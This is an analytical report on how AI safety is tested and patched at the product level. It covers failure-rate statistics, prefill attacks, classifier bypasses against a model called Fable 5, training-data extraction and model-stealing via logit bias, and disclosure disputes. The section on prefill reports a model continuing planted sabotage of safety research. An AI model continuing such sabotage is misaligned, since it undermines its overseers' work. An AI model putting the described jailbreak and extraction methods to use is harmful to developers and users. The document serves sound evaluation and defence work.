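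To show that a failure rate is below 0.01%, an evaluator needs about 30,000 attempts with no failures. At a minute each, typing them into a chat window would take 500 hours. Automation reduces this work. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* used automated browser sessions to collect 4,812 responses, half of them through the ChatGPT website. If all 2,406 website responses had been free of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 0.12%. But they came from 401 questions, each asked three times under each search setting, and repeats of one question are not fully independent. Counting each question once would put the bound closer to 0.75%.

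The same calculation applies to a fix. Anthropic claims to block one technique against Fable 5 in over 99% of cases, a failure rate below 1%. To support that claim, an outsider would need to see about 300 attempts blocked in a row.

All of this assumes that the attempts resemble the ones the evaluator cares about, which is reasonable for ordinary users asking ordinary questions but not for determined attackers. According to Anthropic, a private competition to break Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards had received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.15% on the success rate. Yet testers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) needed only a few hours with the launch version of the safeguards to develop a jailbreak that got answers to single offensive cybersecurity questions. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the competition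 asked for completed tasks and UK AISI could not yet get the model through long tasks reliably. But the competitors also had no API access and could not rewind a conversation after a block, so their failures can't be used to bound the success rate of people with better tools.

### Is the app always safer than the API?

An evaluator can run the same prompts with and without the product's system prompt and compare the results. Anthropic did this with a set of harmful single requests on Fable 5, using the API without a system prompt and then a near-final version of the claude.ai system prompt. The share of answers that facilitated harm fell from 3.06% to 1.49%, so the weakness was smaller but still present with the claude.ai prompt. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.01% to 0.49%. Anthropic chose the prompts and produced the figures itself, and it describes them as a snapshot from early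 June 2026.

In longer conversations about child safety, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved appropriately 92% of the time through the API but only 85% of the time on claude.ai. The margins of error (3 and 4 percentage points) just touch, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, it would be unwise to test only the API and assume that the app does at least as well.

Outside researchers have found differences between the API and the web interface in both directions. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, sent sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT and found that moderation was systematically less restrictive through the API. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models through both routes. The models scored lower on hostility and aggression through the API, although the researchers thought one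 might expect stronger safety restrictions in the interface. Questionnaire scores are weak evidence about whether a model would help an attacker, but they are a reason not to assume which route is safer.

In a study by Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues, reported by The Decoder, users asked ChatGPT for a wider range of news sources, and it listed 1.4 times as many sites as usual through the API and 1.9 times as many through the web interface. The extra sources included more politically biased and propaganda outlets, so web users got more variety and possibly more unreliable material.

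None of these studies checked whether a flaw reported to a developer also appeared in a product. They show that an API result can be misleading about an app, but they don't provide a correction factor that evaluators could apply to other weaknesses.

### What outsiders cannot see

A refusal in an app can come from the model, from a hidden system prompt, or from a classifier that sent the request to a different model, and an evaluator often can't tell which.

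Such rerouting made Fable 5 harder to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, sent flagged prompts to Claude Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Evaluators had to search the logs to find out which answers had come from Fable 5. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 for misuse with its safeguards running, requests fell back to Opus in over half of the conversations. An evaluator who overlooked the log entries in a test like that would report the combined behavior of two models as Fable 5's.

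*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from the first version of the Fable 5 system card about measures that limited the model's effectiveness on requests to develop frontier language models. As the title suggests, users would not have known when this was happening. An evaluator who tested the model with these measures in place might have concluded that Fable 5 was bad at that kind of work. Within two days of the release, Anthropic replaced the measures with a fallback to an Opus model.

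Developers also change their products without announcing it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, points out that these updates can change a model while its name stays the same, whether researchers reach it through an app or an API. In the news study, ChatGPT's range of sources shifted from week to week over five weeks. An evaluator who tests the API one week and the app the next could mistake an update for a difference between the two. Alternating between them on the same days avoids most of this problem.

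In a staged rollout, a developer gives a new version to some users before others, so two testers using the same app at the same time can get different systems. Rules may also vary with a user's age, country, subscription or history. For example, a researcher who sends harmful prompts for several days may trigger stricter treatment of their account, which would make the product look safer than it is for everyone else. Using several accounts helps to reveal such differences but doesn't explain them.

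The developer can check its own records, which should show the exact model version, the full text the model received, whether a classifier acted, and what share of users had the same configuration. It can also search real traffic for similar failures, which no outsider can do. The evaluator has to rely on what the developer reports, unless the developer agrees to share more. When UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5, it had some extra access through a non-public API that showed the probabilities the model assigned to certain pieces of its output.

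Narrow questions to the developer are the most useful, such as "Did a classifier stop these 40 requests, sent at these times?" The company can check the answer, and getting it wrong would be awkward. If an evaluator asks only whether the product is protected, the company will probably offer a general reassurance.

### Prefill: a weakness that depends on the interface

Some weaknesses matter only where users have a particular feature, such as prefill. In partial-turn prefill, the API caller writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues from there. In full-turn prefill, the caller writes complete earlier answers on the model's behalf, inserts them into the conversation, and then asks for the next one.

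Anthropic's system card describes Mythos 5 as somewhat more vulnerable to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models. Anthropic found this in its automated audit, in which one AI model wrote harmful answers as if Mythos 5 had given them and another scored how Mythos 5 continued. On full-turn prefill, Mythos 5 was about as vulnerable as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and more vulnerable than Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8.

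UK AISI found a related tendency in a pre-release version of Mythos 5. It gave each model the job of an AI research agent and a planted record in which the model appeared to have already begun sabotaging safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% each for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Without the planted record, Mythos 5 did not sabotage the research.

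Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so it presumably has the same weakness, but who can exploit it depends on the interface. Anthropic does not generally offer partial-turn prefill to outside users for Opus 4.6 or any newer model, including Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so a tester with special access could demonstrate a failure that an ordinary API customer could not reproduce. Anthropic's note about this restriction covers only partial turns. Programs that use a chat model's API usually resend the earlier conversation with each request, and a customer who controls that text can alter the model's previous answers. Someone using a chat app normally types only their own messages.

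For a deliberate attack, the weakness seems to reach some API customers but not ordinary app users. A model might also get into the same position without an attacker. UK AISI suggests that a small misaligned action could lead to a larger one, or that a user's harmful intentions could become clear only after the model has started to help. The model would then have a real record of bad behaviour to continue. An agent that works for hours in a coding tool looks more exposed to this than a chatbot that answers a single question.

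UK AISI considers the higher rate noteworthy but is unsure what it means for deployed models, which may never encounter the situations it planted. All the models it tested could also distinguish its scenarios from real use when asked. Anthropic calls the weakness neither fully novel nor actively dangerous. An evaluator could test whether it reaches a product by giving the agent long tasks in the actual coding tool, without planting anything, and counting how often it continues after a wrong step of its own. Such steps are rare, so this would take many runs.

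### When the fault may be in the product

A product can also fail in a way that the model alone would not. Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher, was using ChatGPT for ordinary purposes when it gave him detailed information unrelated to his conversation. Uzonyi (2026) argues in *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* that this was another user's data, including medical records.

A language model can invent a convincing medical record, so the model might have made everything up, which would be a model-level weakness. Or the software around the model might have mixed up two users' data, which would be a security breach. Running the prompt through the API could not have shown which had happened, because a clean result would have been consistent with both a one-off invention and a fault in a part of ChatGPT that the API does not use.

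Uzonyi reported the problem through OpenAI's programme on Bugcrowd. A reviewer closed his first report as not reproducible, and a related report was marked as a duplicate. After he filed another report, the first was reopened with the explanation that an internal review had confirmed the underlying technical issue, which "occurred only in narrow conditions". The reopened report was rated P1, the level for critical problems, and received a $2,000 bounty.

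| Question | What Uzonyi claims | What OpenAI confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Did ChatGPT give him an unexpected answer? | Yes | Yes. It appeared to contain potentially sensitive information unrelated to his conversation |
| Was the information real and another user's? | Yes | Not confirmed |
| Did it include medical data? | Yes | Not confirmed |
| Was there a technical fault? | Yes, a failure to keep users' data apart | Yes, an underlying issue that it has since addressed |
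| What caused it? | Possibly a mix-up in stored prompts, or a file search that ignored the boundary between users | Not published |

Uzonyi contradicts himself on the most important point, which is whether OpenAI confirmed that the data was authentic. He writes in his abstract that OpenAI later confirmed it, but further down in the same document he writes that it did not. He makes clear that his two explanations of the cause are hypotheses, since he never saw OpenAI's internal records.

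There probably was a real fault in the product, because OpenAI would hardly have treated an ordinary hallucination as a critical security problem. It is unclear from OpenAI's public statements whether the text Uzonyi saw belonged to a real patient.

He recommends that a reviewer with access to internal logs examine any report of exposed personal data before the company closes it as not reproducible. This seems right, especially for a fault that occurs only in narrow conditions. A few retries would usually fail to reproduce such a fault, and even a successful retry would not show whether the first answer contained a real person's data.

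## How can product protections reduce harm when the model itself stays weak?

The harm a model weakness causes depends on how often people run into it and how bad each failure is. If nine in ten of the conversations where a model might fail happen in the developer's own app, a protection in that app can prevent most of the harm without changing the model. The developer can often add such a protection quickly, whereas a change to the model's training usually has to wait for another release. The protection doesn't help people who use the model outside the app.

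### The self-harm regression in Claude Fable 5

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic tested how it handled conversations about suicide and self-harm. To test longer conversations, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's situation, aims and tactics, and a Claude model plays that user. The conversation passes only if the tested model responds appropriately throughout. Anthropic also tests replies to single messages, both ones that suggest the writer may be at risk and harmless questions on the same subject.

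| Test on suicide and self-harm | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Long conversations handled appropriately, Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| The same, Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| The same, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |
| Single risky messages answered harmlessly, Fable 5 | 99.34% | 99.95% |
| Single harmless messages refused, Fable 5 | 0.00% | 0.45% |

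With the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5's failure rate in long conversations fell from 42% to 4%. The test was small. If Anthropic used the usual 95% margins of error, they imply only 40 to 50 conversations each with and without the prompt, so the 4% may represent two failures. But the difference is much too large to be due to chance.

The figures compare the whole claude.ai prompt with no prompt. Anthropic revised the prompt before the release to address the problems it had found, but the table does not separate the effect of that revision from that of the older text. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 also did better on claude.ai, so the older text probably accounts for some of the gain.

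The revised prompt reduced some problems more than others. The model had suggested substitutes for self-harm more often than its predecessors, although clinicians disagree about such advice and there is no good evidence that it reduces the urge. It had also sometimes given users a diagnosis they had not mentioned. Both became less frequent with the revised prompt. The prompt only partly corrected the model's occasional endorsement of a user's wish to avoid professional help. It had the least effect on the model's agreement with users that self-harm was an effective way to cope, and Anthropic is considering a correction in training for this. The remaining failures on claude.ai may therefore include some of the more serious ones.

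The prompt prevented about 61 harmful answers for every 10,000 risky single messages, but it also caused about 45 refusals for every 10,000 harmless ones. If people send far more harmless messages than risky ones, the added refusals could outnumber the harmful answers prevented. The prompt still seems worth having, because a bad answer to someone in danger can do much more damage than an unnecessary refusal.

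Anthropic found all this in its own tests, so it had no outside report to handle and could change the prompt before the public used the model.

### Who protects the users of other companies' apps?

In the system card, Anthropic encourages developers who build on the API to add comparable safeguards wherever users may be in distress. Its Usage Policy requires additional safeguards for apps that serve minors, but for an app such as a companion for lonely adults, the system card includes only this general encouragement.

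The 58% does not predict how such apps will behave, because most of their developers presumably write some kind of system prompt, which may help or may make things worse. Anthropic publishes the claude.ai prompt, so developers can copy its safety instructions. But the instructions may work differently alongside a persona that always agrees with the user, and a developer would need to run long test conversations to find out. A small company may not know the problem exists unless someone there has read the mental health chapter of a very long system card.

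One correction in the claude.ai prompt directs people with eating disorders to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline, because an older helpline, run by NEDA, has closed. Anthropic warns that the model may still mention the old helpline when used through the API. An app developer could fix this with one sentence, but would first need to know about the problem.

An app that shows summaries of the model's reasoning can also expose sensitive material that the model correctly left out of its final answer. In a small number of test cases, including some on child safety, the summaries contained such material. Anthropic advises API customers to limit who sees these summaries if minors or people with bad intentions may be using the app.

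Anthropic's cybersecurity and biology classifiers already cover API customers. Anthropic could add a similar check for self-harm, which would reach every app at once. The check would also interfere with legitimate services, such as one that trains crisis counsellors through role-play, but that is a stronger reason to let some customers turn it off than to leave it off by default.

### What each protection stops and what it costs

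A system prompt is the easiest protection to change, because the operator only has to edit text. The operator can also use it to make fine distinctions. Anthropic used Fable 5's prompt to stop the model from giving doses and combinations of illegal drugs as harm reduction, while still allowing information that could save a life in the moment. Harmful answers on this subject became much less common on claude.ai. But a prompt works only if the model follows it, and a determined user can try to argue the model out of doing so.

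Classifiers are harder to bypass by persuasion because they are separate from the model answering. In one test, an automated attacker built on an older Claude model tried to get models to complete short offensive cybersecurity tasks, with up to 400 turns and the ability to go back whenever a safeguard blocked it. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, under those models' standard protections, but only 5% with Fable 5. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts against very similar protections on Opus 4.8. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, but no universal jailbreak.

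Skilled people with more time did better. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, bypassed an early version of the safeguards and was then able to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It needed five days to adapt its method to the launch version. Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and plans to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public.

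Classifiers also block harmless work. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, states that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. That could still mean tens of thousands of interruptions per million sessions. Anthropic chose broad classifiers so that it could release the model sooner, and planned to make them more precise afterwards. It seems to have made some progress, since a review of the next version's system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, describes false alarms as less of a problem than at Fable 5's launch. Developers can also add a classifier for a newly reported technique, as Anthropic did after the report from Amazon's researchers.

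A fallback model makes these mistakes less disruptive because the user still gets an answer. It works where the danger comes from the stronger model's abilities, as with writing software exploits. It would not have solved the self-harm problem, because Opus 4.8 handled the long conversations about as badly through the API as Fable 5 did, and worse on claude.ai. Telling users about the switch is honest, but it also lets attackers see which requests trigger the classifier.

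Access limits, such as the vetting for Mythos 5, keep the least protected version away from most people. Anthropic was preparing a similar scheme for biologists who need the abilities that Fable 5 blocks. Vetting takes time and shuts out legitimate researchers who don't qualify or never apply. It also doesn't help if somebody steals the model, because the thief would have it without the product's protections. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights, but does not believe that such states are currently prioritizing this.

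Monitoring usually comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, and a review the next day may be of little use to someone in a mental health crisis. But it lets a developer close the accounts of people who keep seeking harmful answers, or notice that a classifier has stopped working, which matters if the developer expects its classifiers to fail eventually. It also somewhat reduces users' privacy, because the developer has to keep and search their conversations.

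### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a model has a million conversations on a sensitive subject and fails in 2% of them. A system prompt prevents 80% of the failures, and a classifier catches 95% of those that remain. The final failure rate is

0.02 × (1 − 0.80) × (1 − 0.95) = 0.0002, or 0.02%.

The prompt reduces 20,000 failures to 4,000, and the classifier reduces 4,000 to 200.

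The classifier's 95% catch rate has to hold for the failures that the prompt missed, and these may be unusually hard to catch. A conversation that leads a model to ignore its instructions may be in an uncommon language or have a hidden meaning, and a classifier may well miss it for the same reason. If the classifier catches only half of the remaining 4,000 failures, 2,000 get through, or 0.2%, which is ten times as many as at a 95% catch rate.

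Testing the classifier by itself might not reveal this. If it misses 2,000 of the original 20,000 failures, its catch rate is 90%. But if the prompt also misses all 2,000, the classifier catches only half of the 4,000 failures that reach it in the product. The developer therefore has to test the two protections together.

Now suppose that 10% of the conversations take place in apps with neither protection.

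| Situation | Failures in 900,000 protected conversations | Failures in 100,000 unprotected conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier catches 95% of what the prompt misses | 180 | 2,000 | 2,180 |
| Classifier catches 50% of what the prompt misses | 1,800 | 2,000 | 3,800 |
| Classifier catches 95%, and the other apps adopt the system prompt | 180 | 400 | 580 |
| Classifier catches 95%, and retraining halves the model's own failure rate | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |

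With the better classifier, the unprotected tenth of the conversations produces about 92% of all failures. Making the main app perfect would then prevent only 180 more failures. Persuading the other apps to use the same system prompt would prevent 1,600, which is more than retraining would prevent by halving the model's failure rate. In practice, retraining may be easier, because it reaches every app that moves to the new model without anyone having to persuade hundreds of small companies.

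The calculation treats the share of unprotected conversations as fixed. This is reasonable for people in distress, who talk to whichever app they already use, but not for attackers, who can look for an unprotected route and send all their requests through it. Protecting 90% of traffic might therefore prevent most accidental harm but hardly any deliberate misuse.

### The objection from training-data extraction

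The 2023 ChatGPT finding led to a well-known argument that protections of this kind don't fix the underlying problem. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) studied how much training data language models memorise and can be made to repeat. Under standard tests, the model behind ChatGPT appeared to have memorised almost nothing. The researchers then found a kind of prompt that made it abandon its usual assistant behaviour and repeat training data about 150 times as often as normal.

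To check whether the model was reproducing existing text, the researchers combined several public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte dataset and searched it for exact matches of at least 50 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). They recovered more than 10,000 matching examples for about $200 in API fees. Some of the output contained people's contact details.

The team first noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 and understood what it was on 31 July. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later, on 28 November. By then, ChatGPT declined the request when reporters tried it, according to 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*.

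The researchers did not regard the problem as solved. In *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, an article that accompanied the paper, they distinguished a vulnerability from an exploit, which is a particular attack on it. They wrote that a filter could easily recognise their prompt but would be "just a patch to the exploit, not a fix for the vulnerability", because the model would still have memorised the text and somebody could extract it with an unrelated attack.

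Some evidence soon suggested that the patch had gaps. A journalist at The Decoder tried the prompt on the same model through two APIs. OpenAI's API produced no leak, but the version on Microsoft's Azure cloud service still drifted into unrelated text. The journalist could not confirm that this text was training data, so the result is only a hint that the fix had not reached every product. The 2023 paper had described one attack on models like ChatGPT. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) later described two, which together recovered thousands of training examples.

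A protection can also mislead the developer. In this case, ChatGPT's assistant training had hidden the memorisation so well that ordinary tests missed it, and the researchers knew of nobody who had noticed it in what they estimated was over a billion hours of use. The failure was negligible in ordinary use, but serious because of what an attacker could get for $200. A developer can therefore estimate the risk from ordinary use correctly and still know very little about the risk from deliberate attacks.

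### A flaw that OpenAI and Google handled in their APIs

The following year, some of the same researchers reported a weakness that was much easier to handle outside the model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that API customers could work out part of a model that its developer kept secret.

A language model's last step turns an internal list of h numbers into a score for each token it could write next. The value h, called the hidden dimension, is a rough guide to the model's size. The vocabulary is much larger. One version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, turns 4,096 internal numbers into 32,000 scores. If H contains the internal numbers for many different prompts and W is the model's last layer, the scores are

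Q = W × H.

Everything in Q passes through only h numbers, so Q can contain at most h independent lists of scores. Once a researcher has collected more than h lists, any further list is a combination of earlier ones, and the researcher can find h by counting the independent ones. The researcher can also recover W from the same data, up to a transformation that they cannot undo.

No commercial API returned complete lists of scores, but the researchers could reconstruct them from two features that OpenAI and Google offered. One showed the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The other, called logit bias, let customers raise or lower the score of a chosen token, which is useful for keeping a model's answers to a fixed format. With OpenAI's permission, the team extracted the last layers of two of the company's older models for under $20. They also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo,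 which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish.

The researchers notified the affected companies in December 2023. According to their announcement, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API after a standard 90-day period, and OpenAI changed its API on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited the use of the two features in the same request. The researchers acknowledge in the announcement that this made the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. In the paper, they estimated that having both features cut the cost of the attack by about a factor of ten.

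The other options would have been worse for customers. Removing logit bias would have broken legitimate software. Adding random noise to the scores would have made them less useful, and limiting suspicious queries would have required the company to track all its customers' queries. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so the attack did not work on its models.

The models Carlini and colleagues studied were working as intended, but the API revealed too much about them, so changing the models would have made little sense. Nearly every language model has a hidden dimension far smaller than its vocabulary, and the redesign the researchers considered would have made the last layer very inefficient. They also saw no immediate practical harm from someone learning that layer.

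Other researchers have continued to find leaks. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) noted that OpenAI's API still offered logit bias and the probability of the most likely token, which was enough to work out other tokens' probabilities. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that by July 2026 most commercial providers had removed logit bias and showed only the probability of the token the model wrote.

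Ellis and colleagues estimated the hidden dimension of 32 open models under those tighter rules. Their estimates were off by 23% on average, and four were exact. They also used response times to estimate the number of layers and the total size, with errors of around 53% for models above three billion parameters. For models of that scale, they needed more than 200 billion tokens, so a rough estimate would cost over $200,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. Carlini and colleagues had found the exact hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo for as little as $200. Outsiders can still extract some information, but the restrictions seem to have made this too expensive for most people.

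Hiding all probabilities may not fully protect a model's scores if the API still allows logit bias. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that the way computers round numbers reveals information about the hidden scores in such APIs. Under certain assumptions, they could recover a pair of scores exactly in at most 52 queries. They also worked out a change to the order of the arithmetic that would suppress part of the leak without retraining.

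### Does a quick fix buy time for a repair?

Defenders of partial fixes can argue that such fixes reduce harm even if everything Nasr and colleagues say about exploits is true. A developer that learns of a flaw today may need months to retrain the model, and people keep using the current one in the meantime. A prompt or filter that stops most failures in those months prevents real harm, even if somebody later gets around it. If the developer adds it during the disclosure period, the product is also less exposed when the finder publishes.

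For some problems, the quick fix may also be the right permanent one. Helplines close and laws change after a model is trained, so such facts are better kept in a system prompt, where they can be updated. The API leaks also belong in this group. But a quick fix in one product is not a permanent solution when a model tells a distressed user that self-harm is an effective way to cope, because every new app built on that model starts with the same fault.

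In that case, the argument depends on whether the developer uses the time to retrain the model. Once the main product performs well, the developer is under less pressure to retrain, and the remaining failures mostly affect other companies' customers. A developer that tests only its finished product may not notice that the model has become worse. Anthropic avoids that mistake by running its tests on suicide and self-harm without the system prompt. It explains in a separate post on user well-being that this gives a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies.

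Those tests do not yet show that the problem has been fixed. From Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, the share of long self-harm conversations handled appropriately fell in API tests and rose on claude.ai. The margins of error for the API figures overlap, and the models differ in other ways, so the API decline may not be real. Still, the product improved without an improvement in the underlying model. Anthropic had already flagged the advice about substitutes for self-harm in earlier system cards, and this model gave it more often.

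Later releases still relied on the prompt to handle harmful requests in general. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled these requests better on claude.ai than through the API without a system prompt. In September, Anthropic again credited the claude.ai safety instructions with improving how its 5.1 models handled harm. Without those instructions, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

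## What happened when Amazon researchers reported a flaw in Claude Fable 5, and how is such a flaw graded?

Anthropic improved Fable 5's answers about self-harm before the public had used the model. It made its next correction while the model was offline for every customer and the US government was deciding when it could return. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way to get cybersecurity help that Fable 5's classifiers should have blocked. The government responded with export controls, which it had never before used to restrict an AI model. People who had seen Amazon's report disagreed about whether it described a jailbreak.

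### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and gave the less protected Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and the government had not objected.

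On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials what his researchers had found. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, cite two sources familiar with Amazon who say he did so almost by accident. He mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else, and officials advised him to speak to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, which he did. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models. Axios describes a more deliberate disclosure, in which Amazon called officials that night to share a report.

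At least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that these companies had also found a workaround. Neither account explains what they found.

Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had on Friday, 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to get the company to withdraw the model. The Wall Street Journal put the warning at nearly 24 hours, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. A source on Anthropic's side said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, mentioned a national security threat without giving details, and allowed 90 minutes to take both models down. Both sides could be partly right if the earlier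 conversations covered the jailbreak but did not treat it as a national security threat.

Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter imposing the controls. Anthropic needed approval to offer either model to anyone abroad or to a foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026) had set up a script to test his API access, and the model stopped responding at 9:59 p.m.

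### Did Anthropic know before the government?

Amazon probably told Anthropic about the flaw before Jassy's calls, but neither company seems to have published the date. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" before the calls, but they don't give a day or a source. If Amazon began testing after the release on Tuesday, Anthropic had at most about two days' head start.

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only "verbal evidence", but that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. Anthropic therefore had a report by then, but it did not say when the report had arrived or who had sent it. In an earlier version of the statement, which Willison had copied, Anthropic wrote simply that it had reviewed "the report". The company apparently became less sure that it and the government were looking at the same document.

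A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. This suggests that Anthropic knew of the finding before the order arrived. But the source could have been referring to Friday's conversations, in which case Anthropic had only hours to respond.

The reason for Amazon's test is just as uncertain. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to Financial Express, which adds that Amazon may also have been testing on its own account. The Executive Brief's *Trump export control order forced Anthropic to disband Mythos derivative Fable 5* reports instead that Anthropic had asked Amazon to review the models before release, but it is a summary of a podcast and the weakest of these sources. The difference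 matters because a tester working for Anthropic would normally owe it some confidentiality, while one working at the government's request would be expected to report to the government.

Amazon has not confirmed any of these versions. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask a large cloud provider about security risks, and that Amazon does not share the details.

Telling a government about a flaw differs from publishing it, but in ordinary coordinated disclosure the developer would still have had weeks to prepare a fix. Instead, Claude Fable 5 became unavailable about three days after release, before there was a fix and before the public knew what the flaw was.

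### What did Amazon's researchers find?

Amazon does not appear to have published its report. The fullest description comes from Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer who runs the consultancy Luta Security. Anthropic gave her the report privately and asked for her opinion. In her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she seems to be the only outside expert to have read it.

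According to Moussouris, the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with flaws already on the public CVE list, and new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review. The researchers then got the information through a request that Moussouris considers ordinary defensive work. They also turned the output into scripts for testing whether a repair had worked, which took several manual steps.

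Moussouris does not consider this a bypass. Defenders have to find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and she thinks a model that cannot help with all three steps is of little use to them. She also argues that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

Anthropic does call it a bypass, but a minor one. It also says that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which sounds more serious. This code may be what Moussouris describes as a test script, since a script that checks a repair often has to trigger the original flaw.

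Anthropic repeated the tasks with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could also find the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos-level models.

Only Anthropic has reported these tests, and it does not give the number of attempts or each model's success rate. Moussouris agrees that other leading models would find the same bugs, but she does not mention testing those models herself.

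The comparison with weaker models also doesn't show what Fable 5 would have done if somebody had used the same technique on code with a flaw that only Mythos 5 can find. If weaker models could find these flaws, they were fairly easy to find, and the ones on the public list may have been described in the models' training data. Anthropic has Mythos 5, so it could test this directly by comparing Fable 5 with and without the technique, but it describes no such test in its post.

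Anthropic's case also depends on what it meant the classifiers to stop. It deliberately gave them a "safety margin", so they block many requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that only gets into this margin obtains help that Anthropic would have preferred to allow. In a longer description from early July, Anthropic put finding flaws that other models can already find in a low-risk category, although it still blocks much of this work. It put finding flaws that other models cannot find in a high-risk category, along with developing exploits. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the flaws in Amazon's report fit the low-risk category. The exploit demonstration is harder to place there, even if other models could produce it.

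The administration made a much more alarming claim, reported by Fox Business, that the workaround unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. No published evidence supports this, and Moussouris's description contradicts it, though officials may have information they have not released. Semafor reported, according to Financial Express, that the government suspected a China-linked group was already using the technique. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it.

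The order is weak evidence that the flaw was serious, because Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons, and the administration had told federal agencies to stop using the models. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. CyberScoop reported that Senator Warner publicly asked whether objective security concerns were driving the decision. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order.

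### The new classifier and the end of the controls

Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington for talks that weekend, but these had ended without agreement by Tuesday, 16 June. On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique Amazon described in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. This claim does not cover reworded versions of the technique, and nobody outside Anthropic has published a test of it.

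Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. A blocked user may therefore get much the same help unless Opus 4.8's safeguards refuse. The classifier adds real protection only if the technique could also have produced something beyond Opus 4.8's abilities, and Anthropic says it produced nothing of that kind.

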